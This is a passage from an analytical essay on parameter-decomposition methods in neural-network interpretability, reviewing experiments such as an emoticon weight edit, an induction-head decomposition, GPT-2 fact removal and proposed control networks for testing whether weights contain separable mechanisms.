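### Rewriting the emoticons

If VPD finds parts that do specific jobs, editing a part should change the job it does. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after the eyes (`:` or `=`). Colons and equals signs have many other uses, so the edit has to depend on whether the text is partway through an emoticon.

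They found six subcomponents in the output matrix of the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon and have little or no activity elsewhere, even on the same characters. They edited only one, which the automatic labelling describes as responding to "punctuation marks starting an emoticon". They kept its read direction v and replaced its write direction u:

```
old part:  u v^T
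new part:  -α ô v^T
new W   =  W - (u + α ô) v^T
```

Here ô is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of the token "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit has a minus sign because this part's dot product with the activations is negative on emoticons. If the dot product is −2 and α is 3, the new part adds 6ô to the stream. If the dot product is zero, the edit changes nothing at that position.

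The edit raised the probability the model gave to "o" at these positions, as intended. To measure unintended effects, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated how far the edited model's predictions diverged from the original's, once over the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and once over tokens from the whole dataset on which the model did not need the edited part.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. They applied LoRA to the same weight matrix and trained it to predict "o" after the eyes and to keep the surrounding predictions as they were. Comparing the methods across a range of strengths, they found:

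| Examples used to train LoRA | Fewer side effects near emoticons | Fewer side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA | hand edit |
| 947 | LoRA | LoRA |

With 947 examples, ordinary fine-tuning did better than the hand edit on both measures. With only ten, it already did better near emoticons, the setting it was trained on. Some of the hand edit's side effects may come from the fourth layer, which processes the added direction before the model makes its prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing a direction that disturbs this layer less, and note that adding ô was the first interpretable technique they tried.

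They also admit that the example was "cherry picked", chosen because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted exclusively to emoticons. The result is therefore little evidence of how often such an edit would work. They think such edits are promising mainly when labelled examples are scarce or when someone wants to understand the change being made. The edit itself needed no training, but it relied on a decomposition that took a great deal of training to produce.

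### What the edit proves about separability

Goodfire draws a stronger conclusion in its summary, that the ability to make such edits "demonstrates that VPD identifies real computational machinery within models". The comparison with LoRA is a reason to doubt this, because LoRA made a more precise change to the same matrix without identifying any of the model's mechanisms. A targeted edit can succeed by adding something new to the weights, even if the weights had no separate part for the behaviour being edited.

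The hand edit can be read in the same way. It adds the rank-one matrix −(u + αô)v^T to W. To succeed, it needs only a direction v that the activations line up with on emoticons and hardly anywhere else. The existence of such a direction is a fact about the model's activations, and a simple classifier trained to recognise emoticons might supply a similar one. The edit removes the old write direction u, which was the part's contribution to the original model, so we can't infer from the edit's success whether u did the job its label suggests.

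The other five emoticon parts also remain in place and presumably still promote the usual mouths, but a strong enough push towards "o" can outweigh them. This shows that one can override the model's emoticon predictions, which is easier than isolating the weights that produce them.

Bushnaq and colleagues' measure of success adds to the uncertainty. They recorded the probability of "o" on tokens where the edited part was active, and they used the same part to select the examples for training LoRA. If the part was inactive on an emoticon, that miss would not have counted as a failure. If it was active on a colon unrelated to an emoticon, a wrong "o" there would have counted as a success, and the global measure of side effects would have excluded that token. A separate, hand-labelled set of emoticons and ordinary colons would solve both problems.

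The edit is evidence for half of what separability requires, namely that removing a part is harmless where its job isn't needed. Where the activations are at right angles to v, neither changing the part's write direction nor removing the part has any effect. If a forceful edit disturbs ordinary text little, simply removing the part would probably disturb it little too. To show that the six emoticon parts do their job, one would have to remove them all without replacing them, and check that the model can no longer complete emoticons but still handles colons in times, lists and code.

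## Other ways of splitting the weights of small transformers

The bracket circuit, the attention behaviours and the emoticon edit all come from one decomposition of one language model. If a network's weights contain real parts, other methods should find similar ones. Researchers have tried several alternatives on small transformers, but the definitions of a part differ so much between methods that two methods could give different results without either being wrong.

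### An induction head

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers before VPD appeared. SPD predicts each subcomponent's importance from the input at a single position, which is a limitation for text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for the output, but such a predictor has to score both the same. Christensen and Smith put a small attention layer before the predictors so that the scores can depend on other tokens and their positions. They also added a loss in which every mask equals the predicted importance, because random masks make training noisy.

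Their first test was a network that has to work in two steps. It receives 64 tokens, among which a special marker appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. It has to output the token that followed the first marker, the answer. The network has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. The expected mechanism, an induction head, is:

1. In the first layer, the answer attends to the marker just before it and records that it follows a marker.
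2. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the answer and copies its identity.

SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix and used very few:

| Matrix | Parts in use | Where the network needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Query, first layer | 1 | at the answer |
| Key, first layer | 1 | at the first marker, and at about 18% of random positions |
| Value, first layer | 1 | at the first marker |
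| Query, second layer | 1 | at the final marker |
| Key, second layer | 1 | at the answer |
| Value, second layer | 11 | at the answer, about five at a time |

This matches the expected mechanism. To check the first step, Christensen and Smith withheld the answer's positional information from the query matrix, and attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The match isn't complete, because the decomposed first layer distributes its attention rather differently from the original. This difference may not matter, since training scored only the prediction at the last token, which most first-layer attention doesn't affect.

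The eleven value parts encode which of about 128 tokens is the answer. Each answer needs five of them, so each part is used for nearly half of the tokens on average. The network has only 16 dimensions per position, so it could hardly store each token separately. Its weights divide into parts for the steps of a procedure, but not into one part per token.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. They used two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", which total fewer than 20 tokens, so the decomposition covers only what the model does on that text.

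With so little text, the decomposition is more likely to contain made-up parts like those in the lookup table, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that output "golf" directly. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced by their decomposed versions, so that a made-up part cannot rely on the rest of the decomposition.

The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, two of these were active only on Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing the directions for one athlete from the original weights sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for that athlete, but had much less effect on the other athlete or on a set of 100 other facts. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

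This comes closer than the other experiments to the discrete storage that Ramsey and colleagues denied, since removing one or two rank-one parts seems to remove one proposition. But a layer with 768 input dimensions can almost always separate a set of fewer than 20 inputs, whatever it has learned. The 100 other facts are better evidence, because the decomposition did not use them. Still, the part for "Woods" might carry all the model's information about the name, so that removing it would be like blanking out the word. Removing that part and then asking the model for other facts about Woods, such as his nationality, would help to settle this.

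Christensen and Smith did not measure how the model performs under the most damaging combination of removals, so the figure of 96 could be far too low, as the 14-part bracket circuit was. They give another reason not to infer from a successful edit where a fact is stored. Deleting the whole MLP layer in which editing the basketball fact works best does not stop the model from producing the fact.

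### Directions that explain gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for parts in a network's gradients. Their method, L3D, takes the output on an input x and the output y on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes how the distance D between the two would change with each weight:

```
G(x) = gradient of D( f(x, W), y ) with respect to W
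G(x) ≈ a1 d1 + a2 d2 + ...      with few nonzero a's
```

If a mechanism is inactive on an input, slightly changing its weights does not change the output, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. L3D therefore learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space such that, for any input, a few of them can rebuild the gradient. These directions do not have to add up to the network's weights, and they have no natural sign or size.

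On the five-feature network, L3D found one direction per feature, nearly parallel to the network's own direction for that feature, as APD and SPD did. The agreement between the three methods is encouraging, although the teams trained separate copies of the network and L3D was set to find exactly five directions.

Chrisman and colleagues then built a network whose mechanisms share weights. It passes ten inputs through five hidden dimensions, and each of its ten outputs is a different weighted sum of all the inputs. Every weight into an output is therefore used for all ten inputs, which is superposed storage on the weak reading. L3D again found one direction per input, and the mixing coefficients computed from these directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

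SPD would probably leave the output matrix whole, as it did in the network with 100 functions, because here too the matrix receives twice as many patterns as it has input dimensions. These patterns overlap, and the ReLU can remove little of the effect on the outputs because all the correct outputs are positive. L3D can give each input its own direction only because its directions don't have to sum to the weights, so the two methods would disagree about this matrix even if both worked perfectly.

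There is also some evidence that L3D finds a stable set of parts. Chrisman and colleagues raised the number of directions from 5 to 15 on a network that squares each of five inputs. Each direction still corresponded to a single input, and a few more went unused. Shifting the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output, though large shifts began to affect the other outputs.

The evidence from a real transformer is weaker. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using 100 directions, with a reconstruction error of 40%. One direction matters most after "Once upon", another after "Thank", and another after "Lily and", where the model has to predict a second name. They hand-picked the ten examples in their main table, but found most of the others interpretable too. Such phrases are so common in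 children's stories that many methods might find them. Chrisman and colleagues also did not test whether removing these directions affects only the matching phrases.

### Parts with few connections

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, define parts by how few connections they have. Their method, SWD, approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly or partly zeros:

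```
W ≈ A B = (column 1 of A)(row 1 of B) + (column 2 of A)(row 2 of B) + ...
```

Each term is a rank-one matrix that reads from a limited number of inputs and writes to a limited number of outputs. SWD chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of text. This objective does not favor parts that are idle on some inputs, so the parts would be separable mechanisms only by chance.

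In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. With about 16,000 tokens of text, SWD raised the model's loss by less than 0.001, while the transcoders needed around two million tokens for similar accuracy. They then looked for small circuits for four tasks, including choosing a pronoun of the right gender. SWD's circuits needed fewer connections than those of the transcoder or a modified VPD.

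Part of this advantage comes from the size of SWD's parts, which average about 1,536 connections at the setting used for the comparison, while a rank-one part without zeros has 3,840. SWD would therefore use fewer connections even with twice as many parts. Yan and colleagues report that it often needs fewer parts as well, which is better evidence in its favor. They also had to change VPD to include it in the comparison. When trained with its original loss on the model's final output, VPD never became accurate enough, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so they trained it to reproduce the matrix's output instead.

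SWD scales well. Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. Replacing all 48 matrices with their parts gave a loss of 3.90, and fine-tuning the parts reduced it to 3.44. But the fine-tuned parts add up to a different network, so they are not strictly parts of GPT-2. Parameter-faithfulness is also weak for single matrices. With more zeros in the factors, the error was 42% of the size of the original GPT-2 matrix. A version that fits the weights without using text reduced this to 37% but predicted text less well. That version cannot identify mechanisms in general, because the right division depends on the inputs.

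### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) come close to testing the weak reading of superposed storage, which is that each weight serves many items. They ask whether one short description can cover all the inputs on which a weight matters. Two of their four models are ordinary dense transformers, and the other two are weight-sparse, meaning that training forced about 98% or 99% of their weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that circuits in such models are about 16 times smaller than in dense models with similar loss.

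For each sampled MLP weight, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set the weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A commercial language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short programs, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". To score a candidate, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it did not. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 100 units, restoring it where the description applies undoes 90 of them, and restoring it elsewhere undoes 5, the description scores 90%. They required a score of at least 75% and rejected descriptions that applied to more than half of all positions.

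| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample of text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These shares exclude weights that are exactly zero. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column, so the figures from ten samples are safer to rely on. The rates also change by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the ranking of the four models stays the same.

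The weak reading predicts the low rates for dense models, but other explanations are possible. Individual weights in the dense models have tiny effects, which are hard to measure. The descriptions also cover only nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that matters whenever the text is about a person. In any case, the result leaves the strong reading open, because separable parts can be spread over many weights.

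In the sparse models, a description shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers. Each of its nine nonzero input weights has its own description, and several of these distinguish numbers by how many digits they have. It is unclear how much this reveals about ordinary networks, since sparse training leaves the network's knowledge spread over far fewer weights.

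### Interference weights

Harmless interference might explain why VPD's decomposition fails under long attacks. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference directly in a model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They studied its virtual weights, which are products of the stored matrices, rather than the stored weights themselves. For example, one virtual weight gives the direct effect of a particular input token on the score of a particular next token.

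The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so almost 17 million virtual weights link input tokens directly to next tokens. The model can't set each of these separately, because they all pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions and the two matrices that produce them hold only about two million numbers. Getting the useful virtual weights right therefore produces others as by-products. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

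Their example is the token "IN" near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest virtual weight pushes the prediction towards "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model normally outweigh it, so it has little effect, but that effect always makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight's effectiveness, how much it changes the model's predictions, and for a sample they also measured helpfulness, how much the loss rises without it. Counting the links to and from transcoder features and through attention, there are 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective ones had these results:

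| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Most of the virtual weights can be set aside with little loss, but this does not isolate the interference. Nearly all of the most effective weights are helpful, but helpful and harmful weights are mixed together in the middle of the range. About half of the sampled weights help at least slightly, so keeping all the helpful ones would leave far more virtual weights than the model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different choice of units, such as parts of speech instead of single tokens, would produce a sparser description.

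Setting a virtual weight aside also doesn't remove anything from the network, because each stored weight contributes to many virtual weights and no edit to the stored weights deletes just one virtual weight. The study makes harmless interference more plausible but doesn't show that it explains VPD's failure, because Turner and colleagues removed weak weights all at once, whereas the attack on VPD searched for the most damaging combination.

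### Do different methods find the same parts?

None of these five studies compares the parts that two methods find in the same network, so they don't show whether different methods find the same parts in a transformer. Yan and colleagues came closest by applying SWD, a transcoder and VPD to one GPT-2 matrix, but they compared accuracy and circuit size. On toy networks, APD, SPD and L3D give similar results for the five features, but APD and SPD give different results for the output matrix of the network with 100 functions.

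A direct test would apply several methods to one trained transformer. Researchers could start with the induction-head network, which would take little compute, and then try the 67-million-parameter model, which would be harder. They would match the parts found by different methods one by one, as Bushnaq and colleagues did between runs of VPD, but would ignore sign and size.

Judging how well two methods agree would require two figures. The first is the similarity between runs of the same method, which was only 0.28 for VPD, because two methods are unlikely to agree better than one agrees with itself. The second is the similarity that arises just because both sets of parts add up to the same matrix. In the four-weight layer, for example, the left column and the sum part have a cosine similarity of 0.67, although they come from divisions that suit different inputs. Yan and colleagues split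 their GPT-2 matrix exactly along random directions as a control, and doing the same here would provide this baseline.

Matching parts one by one would still miss agreement about blocks, because two methods can divide the same block along different directions. A second comparison should therefore start from a behaviour, such as closing angle brackets. Researchers could remove the parts that one method assigns to this behaviour and measure how much of each of the other method's parts is removed as well. If the methods agree, most of what is removed should come from the parts that the second method also assigns to closing brackets.

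Agreement between methods would be most informative when the methods have little in common. SPD and VPD share most of their losses, so they could easily make the same mistakes, whereas L3D and SWD use neither causal importances nor random masks. But L3D can assign a separate direction to each input of a matrix that SPD would correctly leave whole, so researchers would have to work out in advance which disagreements follow from the methods' definitions.

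## What would count as failure

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD to find sparse, removable parts, so the parts it returns should be expected to look sparse and removable. They also assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. If VPD does badly on a network, the network may have no separable parts or VPD's training may have missed them, and if it does well, the training may have produced the parts itself. To test the connectionist claim, researchers need to decide in advance what would count as failure and use control networks for which they know the right answer.

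### Six signs of failure

Each of these results would count against a claim to have found separable mechanisms:

1. The network needs most of the parts on most inputs.
2. Removing the unneeded parts in some other combination than all at once ruins the output.
3. The remainder, the matrix that makes the parts add up exactly to the weights, does much of the work.
4. Different random starting points, settings or methods give different parts.
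5. The parts fail on inputs that played no role in finding them.
6. The effect of removing two parts together is unpredictable from the effects of removing each one alone.

For the first sign, the right comparison is with the rank of the matrices, as Bushnaq and colleagues advise other users of VPD.

Predicting joint effects requires a rule. Suppose two parts each add something to the score of the same token and do not otherwise affect each other. Removing either part then multiplies the token's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by a fixed factor, so

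```
odds without both = (odds without A × odds without B) / original odds
```

The bracket study allows one such check. The language model's odds for the closing angle bracket fell from 1.208 to 0.321 without the main part in the third layer's MLP, and to 0.188 without the main part in the fourth layer's MLP instead. The rule predicts odds of 0.050 without both parts, or a probability of 0.048, and the measured probability was 0.046. This agreement is encouraging because the third layer feeds the fourth, so the two parts could easily have interfered. However, the check covers only one pair of parts on one text.

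For other pairs, Bushnaq and colleagues have only what they call a crude measure, which covers parts of the matrix that feeds each MLP's neurons. They multiply how strongly two parts write to the same neurons by how often both are strongly active on the same token, then scale the result so that a part's interaction with itself is 1. In the first layer, most pairs score far below 1. Many of the exceptions lie inside a single component or involve a few parts that interact with almost everything. The second layer has particularly many interactions, and the researchers suspect that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". The measure doesn't account for how much an interaction changes the model's output, which is the concern of the sixth sign.

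### The cases compared

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), a version of VPD designed to find only the parts a network needs on chosen inputs. It trains on the chosen inputs and ordinary text side by side. On the chosen inputs, tPD applies adversarial masks to the remainder, so the parts must account for the network's behavior on their own. On ordinary text, the remainder is always switched on, so mechanisms that the chosen inputs don't use can stay there undivided.

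The chosen inputs were two pieces of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". tPD found 248 parts in a 12-layer language model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Some parts mattered for only one of the two prompts, and removing them erased that prompt's completion but barely changed the model's predictions on other text, with a KL divergence below 0.01.

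The table marks each case at the settings its researchers preferred. "Unmeasured" means that no published figure settles the matter.

| Case | Few parts needed | Survives other removals | Remainder idle | Same parts again | Works on new inputs | Joint effects predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features (SPD) | passed | unmeasured | passed | passed | passed | unmeasured |
| Inserted identity matrix (SPD) | failed | unmeasured | passed | mixed | passed | unmeasured |
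| 100 functions, input matrix (SPD) | passed | unmeasured | passed | passed | passed | unmeasured |
| 100 functions, output matrix (SPD) | failed | unmeasured | passed | failed | passed | unmeasured |
| Language model, 67 million parameters (VPD) | passed | failed | passed | failed | passed | unmeasured |
| Two Python imports (tPD) | passed | unmeasured | passed | mixed | passed | unmeasured |

Several of the tests were easy to pass. The toy networks receive fresh random inputs at every training step, so their parts could hardly fail on new ones. The input matrix with 100 functions divides cleanly because of algebra. Many of the matrices that process the two imports probably do too, since two three-token prompts place few constraints on a layer with hundreds of dimensions.

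The language model's pass on new inputs is stronger evidence. Under random masks, the decomposed model's KL divergence from the original was 0.242 at the end of training and 0.238 on held-out text, so VPD had not just memorised its training text. But both texts came from the same collection, and nobody has reported how the parts perform on a very different kind of text.

The failures also need careful interpretation. SPD did not find a division of the identity matrix with few needed parts, which is the correct result because no better division exists. The output matrix fails on repeatability because APD and SPD divided it differently, and their developers now think that APD was wrong. In the language model, the attack that ruins the output may partly exploit harmless interference, and different runs may produce different parts but the same larger blocks.

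Even so, the first two columns matter most for the strong reading of superposed storage, and they have to be read together, because a small number of needed parts means little unless the network works without the others. Only the language model has a result in both columns, and it passed one test and failed the other. The strong reading's most definite prediction is about the network of Ramsey and colleagues, which is missing from the table because nobody has decomposed it.

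### A weak method or an inseparable network

Finding a sum of simple parts that passes every check shows that the network has separable parts, but failing to find one doesn't show that it has none, because another method might still succeed. This has already happened on toy networks, where SPD could handle the inserted identity matrix and APD could not. It has also happened on the language model, where Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with and without its adversarial loss and kept everything else the same. The adversarial loss greatly improved the predictions under masks that removed most of every unneeded part. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the worse result without the adversarial loss was due to the method.

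A badly chosen importance penalty can also produce either of the first two signs of failure, so a claim that a network is inseparable should rest on results from the whole range of penalties. If the network has no separable parts, accuracy should fall badly at every penalty high enough to leave only a few parts in use.

In small networks, counting dimensions can settle whether the weights contain separable mechanisms, as in the arguments about the output matrix with 100 functions and the input code of Ramsey and colleagues. These arguments apply to a single matrix and exact removal, so we can conclude little from them about a language model with many layers, where later nonlinear functions can hide small errors.

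For large networks, the evidence for real inseparability has to be indirect. One sign would be that new ways of training and attacking the decomposition all reach the same limit. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is still achievable, so parameter decomposition does not seem to have reached such a limit. Another sign would be that a method that fails on the network finds parts, at the same settings, in a comparable network that is known to have them.

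### Networks without learned mechanisms

The most obvious control is a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

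According to the paper, sparse autoencoders, a common form of sparse dictionary learning, find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, much as an fMRI study found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Methods for finding circuits can also return explanations of random networks. There appears to be no published attempt to run APD, SPD or VPD on a random or weight-shuffled network, so we don't know how sparse and tidy the results would look.

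As a random baseline for the published comparisons between runs, Bushnaq and colleagues and Vigouroux and Sharkey both compared a finished decomposition with an untrained one. This shows that two runs agree better than random directions would, but not that they agree better than two runs on a *random network*. Those runs would also share weights and inputs, and might agree quite well for that reason alone.

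Shuffling the entries of one matrix in a trained language model would provide a better control than using an untrained model, because the rest of the trained model still responds strongly to the matrix's output. An untrained model's weights usually start out so small that it gives every token nearly the same probability. Removing all of its parts would hardly change the output, so VPD might classify none of them as necessary. Researchers would decompose the shuffled matrix and the original, and compare how many parts each needs for the same accuracy. They should measure accuracy relative to the damage from removing the whole matrix.

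In the network with 100 functions, a shuffled input matrix should still need only one part per active input, because the 100 input directions stay independent however the weights are arranged. If SPD found this, it would confirm that the same division in the trained matrix is not evidence of learning. This control would also be useful for the SPD decomposition of two facts in GPT-2, which used fewer than 20 tokens of text.

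One shuffled network is not enough, because it might be unusually easy or hard to divide. *The Dead Salmons* notes that 20 random controls allow a standard statistical test. If the trained network were no different from the controls, it would do better than all 20 with a probability of 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Each control for VPD requires a new decomposition, which takes more computing than training the language model did, although the paper argues that such controls usually take little. Targeted decomposition could reduce the computing needed. Vigouroux and Sharkey used it to extract the parts that the 67-million-parameter model uses on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, with about 7% of the computing of the full decomposition. Twenty controls of that size would take about 1.4 times as much computing as one full decomposition.

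### Networks built without separable parts

A random network may still divide easily if it receives few inputs, so researchers should also test the methods on networks that cannot be divided. SPD passed one such control, the inserted identity matrix, but that test was very small and the researchers knew the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a larger version, with an identity matrix inside a language model, but it does not seem to have been tried.

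A memory like the one for roses and steaks would be closer to the connectionist claim. It has four visual units, so it can keep at most four independent pairs apart. If it stores ten random pairs, any four of the visual patterns will almost certainly span all four dimensions, so a part that returns zero for nine of the patterns also returns zero for the tenth. Each pair adds its own matrix to the weights, but removing any of these matrices disturbs other pairs. The memory's poor recall doesn't matter, because a decomposition has to reproduce what the network does, including its errors.

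SPD or VPD should show that this memory needs nearly all of its parts on nearly every input. If either method instead returned ten neat parts, one for each pair, that would cast doubt on the neat parts it finds in other networks. The experiment would take very little computation, and a larger version could have the same dimensions as a matrix in a real language model.

### Planted mechanisms

The opposite control is a network deliberately given separable parts. Braun and colleagues built one by hand, with four wavy curves, and had to pick the decomposition they published from many runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained another to contain two mechanisms for the same job, and tPD missed many of the planted parts.

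Their network receives a number from 1 to 15 and an equals sign, and has to copy the number. It has two attention layers with one head each. During training, the researchers switched off each layer's contribution 40% of the time, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to copy the number without the other. Either layer is enough in the trained network, just as either of Clouseau's two beliefs about the hotel and the train is enough.

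If a network contains two copies of a mechanism, a method that keeps as few parts as possible may keep only one. To test whether tPD had left such copies in the remainder, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each part both from the full network and from a reduced network containing only the parts that tPD rated as active. Removing a part that has a hidden duplicate should do little damage in the full network and much more in the reduced one. They flagged parts whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full network and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one. Many of the attention parts met both conditions.

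The same check found no clear sign of hidden duplicates for the Python imports, but some preliminary evidence of them for CSS. The check is coarse and applies to only a small fraction of parts, because it requires the duplicate to make up almost completely for the loss. VPD and SPD may also leave duplicates hidden, since they too reward decompositions for needing few parts.

This control also complicates the sixth sign of failure. Removing either layer alone does almost nothing, so the rule for joint effects predicts that removing both will do almost nothing. But removing both destroys the network's ability to copy. The prediction fails even though the two layers are as separate as two mechanisms can be, so unpredictable joint effects are evidence against separability only after researchers have ruled out duplicates.

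The people who decomposed the two planted networks knew what to look for. This matters because APD's developers tuned the method towards known answers, and because the accepted answer for the network with 100 functions changed after SPD was run. In a better experiment, one team would prepare a set of networks, some with planted parts, some with duplicates and some with no separable parts. A second team would receive only the weights and inputs, and would have to commit to its settings and answers before learning which network was which. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on parameter decomposition.

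Together, the controls would separate explanations that a single decomposition cannot:

| Network with planted parts | Network without separable parts | Trained network | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method finds the parts | Does not divide | Divides | The trained network has separable parts |
| Method finds the parts | Does not divide | Does not divide | The trained network's storage is superposed in the strong sense |
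| Method misses the parts | Does not divide | Does not divide | The method is too weak to tell |
| Either result | Divides | Divides | The method invents parts |

"Divides" here has to mean that the number of needed parts also stays small under the other removals. Otherwise the lookup table, with its made-up part for each input, would count as a success.

### The holist's reply

A holist, meaning someone who holds the strong reading of superposed storage, can accept every number in the earlier sections and still argue that researchers imposed the separability. They rewarded the method for using few parts, chose the inputs on which it had to work, and in VPD's case trained a network eight times the size of the language model to decide which parts to keep. The holist concludes that researchers could find parts in anything with this much help.

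The result of a targeted decomposition can depend on which inputs are chosen. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied the method to the five-feature network with the inserted identity matrix. When their chosen inputs contained only the second feature, the method returned a single rank-one part of the identity, which passed that feature through. When the inputs contained three of the features, it returned the whole rank-two matrix from the same weights. The rank-one part looked like a mechanism for the second feature, but it was part of a block that cannot be divided by feature.

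The same thing may have happened in language models. On the two Python imports, tPD needed 77 parts in the 67-million-parameter model, whereas the full decomposition of that model activates 1,708 on the same text. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that tPD can merge parts that always work together on the chosen inputs, even if they belong to different mechanisms. The number of parts behind a behaviour therefore depends partly on which other behaviours researchers include.

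This refutes the claim that the weights contain one set of parts regardless of the inputs, but the four-weight layer had already done so. This does not save the strong reading, which is also about inputs. When Ramsey and colleagues said that no part of their network encoded a single proposition, they meant the propositions they had trained it on. If a network's weights divide cleanly over everything it learned to handle, a different division over other inputs does little to support holism.

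There is also some evidence that the parts are not arbitrary once the inputs are fixed. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the smaller model for the "numpy" and "pandas" imports separately and for both together. Of the 77 parts in the joint decomposition, 18 closely matched parts found for "numpy" alone, 19 matched parts found for "pandas" alone, and 32 appeared to serve both. Only eight had no strong match. Two runs from different random starting points also gave similar results, especially for the directions that the parts read. But the prompts are nearly identical, and a fairer test would use two large, dissimilar sets of text.

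### The decomposer's reply

A defender of parameter decomposition can answer that a decomposition must meet two conditions that the method can't impose. The parts must add up exactly to weights that somebody else trained, and the output must stay about the same when the unneeded parts are removed in the most damaging way. If a decomposition meets both conditions, it doesn't matter that a loss function rewarded it or that a huge network chose the masks. Similarly, a computer can use any method to factor a large number, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

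The exact sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because random matrices plus a suitable remainder would also add up to the network's weights. Only the ablation tests rule out a remainder that does the network's work, so the reply depends almost entirely on worst-case ablation, which the language model's decomposition has so far failed. Passing would not quite be proof either, because a search for damaging combinations of removals can miss the worst one, whereas multiplying proposed factors always reveals an error.

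The extra conditions exclude some bad decompositions. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the 12-layer model using only the two imports, without ordinary text or a remainder. The resulting parts reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them badly disturbed the model's predictions on other text. tPD found parts that could be removed with almost no side effects on the same model and prompts. If separability could be imposed on any set of parts, the simpler version should have achieved it too.

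In their most interesting experiment, the researchers made a change they had not trained the method for. They picked two pairs of parts in the ninth layer, one pair in the attention block and one in the MLP. Each pair had one part specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas". Within each pair, they swapped the directions the parts write, adjusted the sizes, and left the directions the parts read unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of ordinary code. On most other text its predictions barely changed, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. The researchers report that they chose these pairs in advance and tried no others.

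This is better evidence than the emoticon edit, in which the new write direction came from the model's vocabulary rather than from any of its parts. The swap could work only if each part's own write direction carried the right completion. A holist can still object that the two prompts are easy to tell apart, so any method of finding a direction specific to each might allow the same swap. Someone could test this by repeating the swap with directions taken from the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe these short, memorised sequences as a relatively easy target.

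The holist is right that no published control rules out imposed separability in a language model, though a thorough enough removal test would, as the decomposer says. They could agree on such a test only if both said beforehand what result would change their minds. Ramsey and colleagues did so in 1990, when they accepted that a covert discrete encoding would undermine their argument. Bushnaq and colleagues have yet to settle how much robustness a decomposition needs, so no level of failure would require them to give up the assumption that networks are modular.
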